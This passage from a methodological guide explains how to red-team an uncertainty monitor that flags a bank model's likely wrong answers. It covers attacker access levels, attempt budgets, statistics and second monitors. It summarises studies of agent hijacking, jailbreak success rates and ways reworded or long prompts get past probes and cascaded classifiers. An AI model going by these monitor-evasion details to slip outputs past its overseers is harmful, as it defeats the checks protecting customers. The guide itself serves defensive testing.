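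The tester runs the ordinary questions again on the last day to detect any change to the model, the grader or the threshold during the test. If nothing has changed, the hidden errors should be close to the 40 per thousand in the baseline table.

#### Collect questions the model gets wrong

The test needs one set of questions that the model already gets wrong and the monitor flags, and another set that the model gets right. The tester reports results for the two sets separately because hiding an existing error and causing a new one are not equally hard.

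The first set takes a lot of grading. The bank's model gets 100 of every 1,000 questions wrong and the monitor flags 60 of those errors, so a tester who wants 200 flagged errors has to grade about 3,300 answers. If a stronger model got only 10 in 1,000 wrong and the monitor flagged the same share, the tester would have to grade about 33,000.

Grading mistakes also become more serious as the model improves. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time and the grader mislabels 2% of answers. Out of a thousand answers, the grader will mark about 30 as wrong, but only about 10 of them will be. The other two thirds of the "errors" in the test set would be right answers, and a monitor would be correct to give them low risk scores. A subject expert can reveal this problem by checking a sample of the supposed hidden errors by hand and repeatedly finding correct answers.

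Harder questions are one solution, but they are expensive to write and don't stay hard. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that cost about $120,000 to write. Humanity's Last Exam was designed to remain difficult, but leading models' accuracy on it rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year. A bank has an advantage because it can write questions about its own unpublished documents, which no model has seen in training.

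#### Making a model uncertain on purpose

Hager and colleagues tried to overcome the shortage by weakening a model. They used either dropout, which randomly sets some of the model's internal values to zero, or unlearning, which trains the model to do worse on material it knows. The weakened model was less reliable on easy questions, which gave them the examples of uncertainty they needed to train a probe. They then used the probe on the original model, whose answers were unaffected.

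Training with dropout made the probes much better calibrated on hard questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 25% of the GPQA questions correctly. On these questions, a probe that read the end of the answer and was trained normally on easy questions had an expected calibration error of 0.551. Training with dropout cut this to 0.179 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.685 to 0.624. The comparison below covers both methods across twelve combinations of model, hard test set and reading position. It includes the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, which reflects both calibration and ranking.

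| Method | Better Brier score | Better AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Unlearning | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The technique therefore helps an operator whose probe is overconfident because it was trained on very few errors, but it does little to separate wrong answers from right ones. Dropout can also worsen calibration on easy material, as it did in five of six cases on a set of school science questions. Hager and colleagues got these results with multiple-choice questions and open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, which they used to simulate the problem that stronger models pose.

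A tester could also attack the weakened model's wrong answers directly, which Hager and colleagues did not try. This might be an easy way to practise, but those errors should not count towards the monitor's hidden-error rate, because the deployed model never made them. Ambiguous or unanswerable questions are probably a poor substitute for real errors, though they are easy to write in large numbers. Hager and colleagues found that probes trained on that kind of uncertainty were no better at recognising gaps in the model's knowledge.

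For the second set of questions, the attack itself causes the errors, and even strong models can be vulnerable. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) found that rewording questions without changing their meaning cut GPT-5-mini's faithfulness to the supplied sources by up to 50 percentage points, from 72% to 22% on one dataset. They did not test a probe, so it is unknown whether a monitor would have flagged the unfaithful answers.

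### Choosing the attackers and what they get

The threat model says who the attacker is. The tester turns this into a list of access levels and decides which ones to run.

| Access level | What the red team receives | Real attacker it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The answers that the system displays | A customer, or someone who edits one document |
| Text and decisions | Also a notice whenever the monitor withholds an answer | A user of a system that announces refusals |
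| Text and scores | Also the risk score for each attempt | A user of a system that displays confidence |
| Text with full knowledge | Also the probe's weights and the threshold | An insider, or an outsider with a stolen copy |

In every row, the red team can change only text. A team that can alter activations or model weights is testing a different threat, and its results belong in a separate table.

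If money is short, the top and bottom rows are the most informative ones to test. The top row is closest to what most operators will face. If a competent team finds nothing under the conditions in the bottom row, a less informed team probably wouldn't either. The full-knowledge team should do at least as well as the text-only team, since it can ignore the extra knowledge. If it does worse, its attack is probably faulty, and the result should not be taken as a sign of robustness.

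#### Who plays the attacker

Google DeepMind's paper recommends separating the red team from the people who build the defence, because the two groups may otherwise share blind spots. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and also open the test to the public through a bounty programme. The contractors would get a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and the bounty hunters would be paid only for results. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, since a shareholder gains when the product passes. Clymer and colleagues also want the team to have at least the same information, tools and access as a real attacker.

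An uncertainty test also needs a subject expert who can tell when an answer is wrong. The tester should pay the team's bonus only for confirmed hidden errors, meaning wrong answers that the monitor scored as low risk. A team that is paid for every low risk score will soon find questions that the model answers correctly. If the submissions include many correct answers with low scores, the bonus is rewarding the wrong thing.

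#### Set a budget of attempts

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attacker is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this in January 2025 for agent hijacking, in which planted text makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

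The increase is smaller than it would be if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, since 25 failures in a row would then almost never happen. Repeated attempts must have failed on some cases, so a tester can't calculate the result of 25 attempts from the result of one and has to run all 25.

Repeated attempts also make a flag more likely to disappear without any attack. Suppose a flagged wrong answer has a 2% chance of losing its flag each time the server reruns the question. Over 25 independent reruns, about 40% of such answers would lose their flag at least once. The real figure would probably be lower, since the same borderline answers would tend to flip each time, but the harmless counterpart of an attack should still get the same number of attempts as the attack.

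The tester has to decide what counts as an attempt. A team with its own copy of the model and probe can try thousands of variations in private and send only the best one to the live service. The number of private attempts and the number of live attempts both matter, because the operator can only notice the live ones. Clymer and colleagues plot each red-teamer's successes against hours worked. If that curve is still climbing when time runs out, the test was too short to conclude that the monitor resists manipulation.

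Some services also suspend users who behave suspiciously, which could end the test early. Clymer and colleagues let the red-teamer continue, record that a ban would have happened, and add the time it would have taken to get round it, which a separate team measures.

### Running the attacks

The red team then tries to make the model give wrong answers with scores below the threshold. Text attacks fall into a few broad families: rewording the question, adding irrelevant text, supplying false or misleading documents, and changing the format or language. The tester labels every attempt with its family.

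#### Confirm that the answer is still wrong

A lower risk score doesn't show that the manipulation fooled the monitor until someone has checked the case. The altered question may have a different meaning that makes the "wrong" answer right. The model may have corrected itself, in which case the score should fall. Or it may have declined to answer, so there is no error for the monitor to miss. The invented figures below show how much this can matter for the bank.

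| Flagged wrong answers the red team attacked | 200 |
|---|---|
| Score fell below the threshold | 50 |
| of which the answer had become right | 12 |
| of which the question had changed its meaning | 8 |
| of which the model had declined to answer | 5 |
| Confirmed hidden errors | 25 |

Without the check, the tester would report a success rate of 25% instead of 12.5%. If the harmless counterpart turned 6 of the same 200 answers into hidden errors, the attack itself accounts for about 19 of the 25 hidden errors.

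The main choice is what to count as the correct answer when the attacker supplies a false document. A model that repeats the document reports its source accurately but states something false. For the bank, the correct answer is the true fee, because that is what the customer will pay. The tester should make this choice before the test and give the red team the correct answers, since a real attacker normally knows which falsehood to promote.

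Graders should not see the risk score or know which answers came from an attack. If they often disagree about whether two questions mean the same thing, the rule for "same question" is too loose.

#### Log the score, the answer and the label

For each attempt, the log should record the original question, the exact text the model received, the answer, the raw risk score, the label and who assigned it. It should also record the access level, the attack family, the attempt number and the versions of the model and probe. The raw score matters more than the flag because it lets the tester see how close failed attacks came and work out what a different threshold would have done. The log should also include token probabilities so the tester can compute the baseline on the same attempts.

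Testers need to log failed attempts as carefully as successful ones, or nobody can calculate the success rate. A simple way to check whether anything is missing from the log is to recompute the scores of twenty random entries on a clean copy of the system.

An entry should also record how much harm the error could do. CAISI's average of 57% covered tasks as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program, and success rates varied widely across tasks. A bank's hidden errors also vary in severity. Misquoting a branch's opening hours would inconvenience a customer, but a customer who is told that a fraudulent transfer is safe could lose their savings.

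### Keeping some attacks unseen

A red team that develops an attack and measures its success on the same questions will overstate that success, because the attack may work only on those questions. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK institute avoided this with AgentDojo by building attacks against Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a random part of the office tasks and measuring success on the rest. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not used for development.

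These figures concern hijacking of a 2024 model, and nobody knows whether uncertainty monitors would show a similar gap. But they show how far a test with old attacks can underestimate an attacker who adapts. Anthropic's upgrade had made the model much more robust to known attacks, so a test using only those attacks would have been falsely reassuring.

Held-out questions are enough to test whether an attack works in general, but testing whether a repair does requires held-out families of attack. The tester keeps at least one whole family from the monitor's developers until the end. If the developers have seen rewording and added text, for instance, the tester might hold back false documents. Holding back a few examples from a family they already know would be a much weaker test, since a retrained probe may only learn to recognise that family's style.

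#### Fix the monitor, then attack it again

After the first round, the developers repair what they can, perhaps by retraining the probe on some of the attacked answers. The second round should include the old attacks, the family of attacks the developers never saw, and new attacks built against the repaired monitor. The table, again with invented figures, shows a pattern that should worry the bank. Each rate is the share of flagged wrong answers that the attack turned into confirmed hidden errors.

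| Attack | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Families the developers saw | 12.5% | 2% |
| Family held back until the end | 12% | 11% |
| Fresh attacks on the repaired monitor | – | 10% |

The second and third rows show that the probe learned to recognise particular attacks and is still about as easy to fool. A report that included only the first row would show a sixfold improvement.

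The tester should also repeat the baseline on ordinary questions, because a repair can reduce hidden errors by flagging nearly everything. If the false positive rate has risen from 27% to 60%, support agents will have lost most of the right answers.

Old attacks remain useful as a quick check after each update, but they become weaker evidence as monitors improve. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, succeeding at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the same holds for uncertainty monitors, a library of attacks collected against last year's probe will provide little evidence about a stronger successor,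 and each round of testing will need people trying to break the current monitor.

Clymer and colleagues have the red team continue working after release and follow the methods that real users are sharing. They also commit the developer to acting before the estimated risk reaches the agreed limit, because a correction might take time (one month in their example). A bank that can tolerate 60 hidden errors per thousand would act when the estimate was at 50 and rising, for example by lowering the threshold or sending questions on certain topics straight to a person.

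## Counting failures and stating how sure the result is

An estimate of 50 hidden errors per thousand questions is below the bank's limit of 60, but the true rate may not be. How far the estimate could be from the true rate depends mostly on how many separate questions the tester used. The estimate itself depends on which total the tester divides the error count by.

### Two rates from one log

Suppose the bank's red team makes one attempt on each of 1,000 questions drawn from ordinary traffic. The model answers 180 of them wrongly, and 54 of the wrong answers score below the threshold. The log gives two rates:

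hidden-error rate among wrong answers = 54/180 = 30%

hidden-error rate among all attempts = 54/1,000 = 5.4%

On the same number of ordinary questions, the monitor missed 40 of 100 wrong answers. The attack therefore lowered the share of wrong answers that the monitor missed from 40% to 30%, but raised the share of all questions that led to a missed wrong answer from 4% to 5.4%. The monitor looks better by the first rate because the attack caused many new errors that it caught, even though more wrong answers reached the support agents. The first rate is one minus the true positive rate and describes the monitor, while the bank's limit applies to the second. Testers should report the counts so that readers can calculate both rates.

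Grading mistakes bias these rates, and a larger test doesn't remove the bias. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for jailbreak tests that carries over:

measured rate = a × true rate + b × (1 − true rate)

where a is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and b is the share of failed attempts that it counts as successes. If the true hidden-error rate is 5%, a is 95% and b is 2%, the measured rate is 6.65%, and the bank appears to break a limit that it actually meets. The bias can also differ between two systems. In one of their examples, an attack works half the time on both systems and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

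### From a count to an interval

The usual 95% interval for a rate p measured on n questions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated model evaluations and found that it is too narrow for small samples. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

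(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval for 54 hidden errors in 1,000 attempts runs from 4.2% to 7.0%. That range includes the bank's limit of 6%, so we can't yet tell from this test whether the bank meets the limit.

The tester also wants to know how many of the 54 hidden errors the attack caused. Suppose the harmless counterpart produces 45 on the same 1,000 questions. If the tester treats the two runs as unrelated, the difference of 9 has an interval from −10 to 28. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing results question by question, because the difficulty of each question then largely cancels out. If 36 questions gave a hidden error in both runs, 18 only under attack and 9 only with the harmless text, the interval shrinks to between −1 and 19. The attack probably did some harm, but even this analysis doesn't quite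 establish it.

#### When the log has no failures

The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work if the red team finds no hidden errors. With p = 0, the interval has zero width, as if the tester had proved that the monitor never fails.

The calculation that gave the number of right answers needed to support a threshold also gives a better bound here. If each attempt independently produces a hidden error with probability p, the chance of seeing no hidden errors in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, that chance is 5% when p is 0.99%. A tester who sees no hidden errors in 300 independent attempts can therefore report a 95% upper bound on p of about 1%. Doctors approximate this bound as 3/n when there are more than 30 cases, a shortcut that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who report operations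 without complications.

The denominator also matters. If the model got only 60 of the 300 attempts wrong, the upper bound on the hidden-error rate among wrong answers is about 5%, because there were only 60 errors the monitor could have missed.

Ruling out lower failure rates takes many more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs about 3,000 clean trials to rule out, in this sense, a 0.1% rate of harmful outputs, ten times as many as for 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved a 1% rate, the tester needs about 3,700 trials before the repair and as many after it. The same calculations apply to hidden errors.

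### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attacker who succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

An attack's success rate can't be interpreted without the number of tries behind it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The first method picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one response. With 392 independent responses, even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The researchers also sent each of 160 unaltered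 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the randomness turned up, and got at least one successful response for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. Much of the success credited to jailbreak methods may therefore come from repeated tries.

### Attempts on the same question

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts often aren't. Suppose an attack always works on one question in a hundred and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries 100 times on a randomly chosen question still has a 1% chance of success. Real questions fall somewhere between these two cases. Some wrong answers score just above the threshold, so rewording easily removes their flag, while others score so high that no rewording removes it.

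Ten attempts on one question give less information than one attempt on each of ten questions. Suppose a red team makes ten attempts on each of 100 questions and gets 50 hidden errors, all on the same five questions. If the tester treats these as 1,000 independent attempts, the interval around the 5% rate runs from 3.8% to 6.5%. That interval is too narrow, because another sample of 100 questions might easily have contained two or nine like those five.

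A clustered bootstrap accounts for the correlation between attempts at the same question. The tester draws 100 questions at random from the log, allowing repeats, keeps all ten attempts at each, and computes the hidden-error rate. After doing this 10,000 times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval, which in this example runs from about 1% to 10%. If the 50 hidden errors had come from 50 different questions, the interval would have been no wider than one that treats every attempt as independent.

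The correction can be large. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and the clustered errors were three times as large. On another reading test they were only 10% larger, so the tester has to calculate the correction for each dataset.

For agents that work in several steps, the unit to resample is the whole task, as in the AgentDojo study by Bhandari and Lingthep. Attempts that share a template or a planted document are also related, so they form a group. Bowyer and colleagues found that both the bootstrap and Miller's formula gave intervals that were too narrow when there were only a few dozen groups. A Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate worked better.

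Resampling doesn't help when the log has no failures, because every resample has none either. The tester can count questions instead of attempts. If 300 attempts without a failure cover only 30 questions, with ten tries on each, the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%, and it applies to the share of questions that produce a failure within ten tries.

#### An adaptive campaign is one trial

When a red-teamer bases each attempt on the result of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts. If a single campaign finds nothing, the upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%, at 95% confidence. A repeat counts as a second trial only if someone else starts from scratch without seeing the first team's notes.

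Published results often leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses, but did not report how many responses were harmful. A reader can calculate an interval for the share of prompts (0.33% to 3.09%) but not for the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience.

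### Many comparisons

A red team that tries five attack families at four access levels produces 20 comparisons with the harmless counterpart. If no attack has any effect and each comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance of at least one false discovery is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the comparisons are independent.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive across the whole set of comparisons at or below 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. With four comparisons and p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two pass and the third fails, though it would have passed an uncorrected test.

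The correction works only if m counts every comparison the tester ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to all pairs of models by default, so that testers can't correct only for the results they chose to report.

Claims that one rate is higher than another need this correction, but a confirmed hidden error does not, however many attempts it took to find.

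### Base rates

A detection rate alone doesn't show how many errors get through, because that number also depends on how much traffic the service handles and how often the model is wrong. David and colleagues measured detection rates of 97.4% for a prompt-injection probe without typos and 85.4% with them. This example applies those rates to a hypothetical uncertainty monitor with a 1% false positive rate, on a service that gives 100,000 answers, 2% of which are wrong.

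| | 97.4% detection | 85.4% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 1,948 | 1,708 |
| Wrong answers missed | 52 | 292 |
| Right answers flagged (false alarms) | 980 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 67% | 64% |

A fall of 12 percentage points in detection means more than five times as many missed errors. Staff who review flagged answers would hardly notice, because about two thirds of the flags are real errors both before and after the fall. An operator who wants to detect the change has to grade a sample of the answers the monitor did not flag.

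The false alarms come from the 98,000 right answers, which outnumber the wrong ones so heavily that even a 1% false positive rate produces 980. Current uncertainty monitors are far less accurate than that. On ordinary questions, the bank has a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.27. At those rates, the same traffic would produce 800 missed errors and 26,460 false alarms.

The figure of 292 also holds only if the manipulation affects every answer. That is plausible for typos, but an attacker who manipulates only 1% of the answers would add two or three missed errors to the 52. Whether those extra errors matter depends on which answers the attacker chose.

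### Why AUROC can hide the failure

At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor catches a wrong answer only if that answer scores higher than about 99% of the right ones. If its score drops slightly below that level, the monitor misses it, but the AUROC barely changes. Suppose 100 wrong answers all score higher than 1,000 right ones, giving an AUROC of 1. The operator sets a threshold that flags the ten highest-scoring right answers along with all the wrong ones. An attack then lowers the scores of 30 wrong answers to below the top 20 right answers but above the other 980. Those 30 still score higher than 98% of the right answers, so the AUROC falls only to 0.994. But they are all below the threshold, so detection falls from 100% to 70%.

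If the tester lowers the threshold until the monitor catches the attacked answers again, the result would not describe the deployed monitor, because the tester would have tuned the threshold with labels that the operator won't have during a real attack. An attacker who knows about the change can also adapt the attack to keep scores below the new threshold. If the operator adopts a lower threshold, the tester should treat it like any other repair and test the monitor again.

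### When the search finds nothing

The 1% bound from 300 clean attempts covers only attempts like those 300. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one distribution of inputs doesn't bound the failure rate on another unless something links the two. A team that only reworded questions has not tested false documents, and 3,000 more rewordings wouldn't change that. In CAISI's hijacking tests, even a very precise interval for the old attacks would not have shown how well the new ones worked.

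A clean result also means little if the team couldn't have found a failure. Kaur recommends a positive control, which here would be a monitor known to be weak, such as a probe trained on too few examples. The same team attacks it under the same conditions as the monitor being tested. Suppose that such campaigns break 90% of weak monitors and 10% of sound ones. A campaign that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the monitor is weak to a ninth of what they were. If campaigns break 85% of sound monitors instead, a clean result cuts the odds only to two thirds of what they were. These rates are invented, and the rate for sound monitors is hard to estimate because the tester needs monitors already known to be sound.

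### A model results table

The table below shows how the bank might report its test, again with invented figures. Every row uses the same 1,000 questions and the frozen threshold. When the team gets ten tries, a question counts once if any try produced a hidden error. The Wilson intervals treat the questions as independent. False alarms are correct answers flagged on the first try.

| Access level | Budget per question | Attempts | Questions with a hidden error | 95% interval | False alarms |
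|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless counterpart | 1 try | 1,000 | 45 | 34 to 60 | 252 of 900 (28%) |
| Harmless counterpart | 10 tries | 10,000 | 58 | 45 to 74 | 252 of 900 (28%) |
| Text only | 1 try | 1,000 | 54 | 42 to 70 | 230 of 820 (28%) |
| Text only | 10 tries | 10,000 | 96 | 79 to 116 | 230 of 820 (28%) |
| Text with full knowledge | 10 live tries, unlimited private ones | 10,000 live | 240 | 215 to 267 | 203 of 700 (29%) |

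With one try, the text-only team produced fewer hidden errors than the limit of 60, but the interval extends to 70. If the rate stayed at 5.4%, the bank would need about 6,000 questions to bring the upper end down to the limit. With ten tries, the whole interval is above 60, so the bank fails, although harmless text alone accounts for 58 of the 96 errors. The result therefore depends on the number of tries, which the bank's requirement did not specify.

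## Adding a second signal the attacker must also defeat

Retraining a probe on the attacks that evaded it may only help it detect those attacks. The bank's main alternative is to add a second monitor that misses different errors, so that an attacker has to get a wrong answer past both.

Suppose the system withholds an answer if either monitor flags it, and each monitor alone misses 20% of wrong answers. The share that gets through is

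joint miss rate = (share the probe misses) × (share of those that the second monitor also misses)

If the failures are independent, the second monitor misses 20% of the errors that got past the probe, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all errors get past both. If both monitors fail on the same cases, 20% still get through, and the second monitor adds overhead without catching any more errors.

A second monitor would also add false alarms. The bank's probe flags 27% of right answers, and a second monitor with the same rate and independent false alarms would raise the total to 47% (1 − 0.73²). To avoid this, the bank would have to raise both thresholds, and each monitor would then miss more errors. A fair comparison between one monitor and two therefore uses the same overall false alarm rate for both.

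### Measuring the overlap

To measure how often the monitors fail together, the red team logs both scores for every confirmed wrong answer. Here are invented results for 200 of them:

| | Second monitor flags | Second monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 136 | 24 |
| Probe misses | 24 | 16 |

Each monitor misses 40 of the 200 errors, or 20%. If their failures were independent, both would miss about 8 of the same errors, but they both miss 16. The second monitor misses 40% of the errors the probe misses, but only 15% of those it catches. The 40% is a rough estimate because it is based on 40 answers (95% interval: 26% to 55%).

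The red team has to fill in this table again with results from attacks, because two monitors that fail on different ordinary questions may still fail together on text chosen to lower both scores. The team should attack each monitor alone and then both at once, and the bank should judge the repair by the results of the attack on both.

Even without an attack, two uncertainty scores can miss the same hallucinations. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) compared semantic entropy with a token-probability score on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions where the model hallucinated had sampled answers that all meant the same thing, so semantic entropy was zero. In 21% to 56% of those cases, the token-probability score was also lower than for the median question without a hallucination. Both signals therefore failed on somewhere between 8% and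 55% of the questions where the model hallucinated. Activations may help catch some of these, since *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) describes wrong trivia answers from Qwen2.5-7B that had confident token probabilities but unusually complex activation patterns.

Monitors with very different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models, which reason before they answer, with decision models, which only return probabilities over a fixed set of answers. Both kinds graded essays, chat replies and other texts, so the evidence comes from grading rather than monitoring. On the most confident errors of Jev, one of the decision models, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors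 were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

For larger panels, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) summarises the overlap in one number. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Its nine language-model judges had φ = 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so a second model from another developer is a sensible starting point. It also found more overlap between more accurate models, so this advantage may shrink as models improve.

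### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Google DeepMind described pairing a probe with a language model to detect misuse rather than wrong answers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read a single middle layer of the model. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

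Most of the design work concerned long prompts, where a harmful request may be a few words among nearly a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts because the harmless text diluted the score. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88%. Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution, but every harmless token then adds a chance of a false alarm. One such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

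Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. They also searched about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best versions are kept. The best of these designs performed about as well as the selected probe.

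They compared the probes with language-model classifiers, which are ordinary models prompted to judge whether a request is harmful.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Reworded attacks missed | 42.46% | 20.65% | 47.56% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 6.06% | 99.13% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% |
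| Weighted overall error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 6.18% |

The selected probe and Flash missed the same share of plain attacks, so testing only on those would have made them look equal. The probe missed about twice as many adversarially reworded attacks as Flash did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the reworded set by rewriting each harmful request as part of a story. An automatic grader checked that the model's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version without safety training gave to the original request. Without this check, a rewording that made the request harmless would have counted as a miss. Feedback did not help the attacking model, since fresh attempts worked better than the same number of attempts that built on one another. A skilled person might use feedback better, so 42.46% is not an upper limit.

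#### The pairing and its cost

Running a comparable language model as a classifier on every prompt could double the cost of a service, while a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as such a classifier. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined a probe with a language model, Flash, in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash for a decision.

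With Flash consulted on about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. (The share is given as about 3% in an appendix.) Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving. Consulting Flash more often than at the best setting increased the overall error, which suggests that the probe was right in some cases where Flash was wrong.

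Anthropic reports similar results for its own misuse monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that a probe combined with a separate text classifier was more robust than either alone. In an earlier version of the system, a small classifier screened traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The final version screens all traffic with a probe and uses less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on everything.

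Neither company's result shows that a pairing would withstand an attacker who studies it. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Their error figures also don't show how many reworded attacks got past both the probe and Flash. If the system flagged a prompt whenever either one did, the joint miss rate could be from 0 to 20.65%, or about 9% if their misses were independent. In a cascade it could be higher still, because Flash never receives the prompts that the probe scores as safe.

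### Errors the second monitor never checks

A cascade saves money by skipping the second monitor when the probe's score is extreme. If the probe is an uncertainty monitor, a wrong answer with a very low risk score goes straight to the user. The attacker is already trying to lower that score, and lowering it far enough now also keeps the answer from reaching the second monitor.

The table shows an invented case with 100 wrong answers and a second monitor that misses 20% of the errors it reads. The attack lowers the probe's scores but has no effect on the second monitor.

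| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | 20 | 50 |
| Between the thresholds | 50 | 20 |
| Above the upper threshold | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden errors if the second monitor reads only the middle group | 30 | 54 |
| Hidden errors if it reads everything the probe doesn't flag | 14 | 14 |

The hallucination detector in *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) has the same gap, although it doesn't use a probe. It samples several answers and consults a second model only when their agreement is in a middle range. If the first model repeats an error every time, its answers agree perfectly and the second model never checks them. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) proves that a cascade can also lose mathematical guarantees, even when each classifier in it has a certificate of robustness.

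The safest repair is to run the second monitor on every answer. If that costs too much, the operator can run it on all answers about high-stakes topics, such as fraud, and on a random sample of the other low-scoring answers. Suppose the bank samples 5% of these and the second monitor catches 80% of the errors in the answers it checks. Each hidden error then has a 4% chance of being caught, so the bank has an 87% chance of finding at least one of 50 (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). Sampling would probably reveal a sustained attack but stop few individual errors.

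Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit randomness by repeating a request until they get a favourable decision. Random sampling doesn't create that problem here as long as it only adds checks to answers that would otherwise have gone straight through.

### A probe on a separate model

The second monitor can read a different model from the one that wrote the answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied uncertainty probes on self-consistent errors, meaning wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. On science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.79 for these errors and 0.92 for other errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for the self-consistent errors, which is worse than guessing. However, different models often make different self-consistent errors. Only 9.6% of those from Qwen2.5-14B were also self-consistent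 errors in Llama 3.1 70B.

Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer, trained another probe on its activations, and combined the two risk scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × score from the answering model + λ × score from the second model

This raised the AUROC for Llama's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The λ chosen on validation data sometimes discarded the original probe, as when Qwen2.5-72B read answers from Qwen2.5-7B and λ was 1. That system is more accurate than the original probe, but an attacker still has only one probe to defeat.

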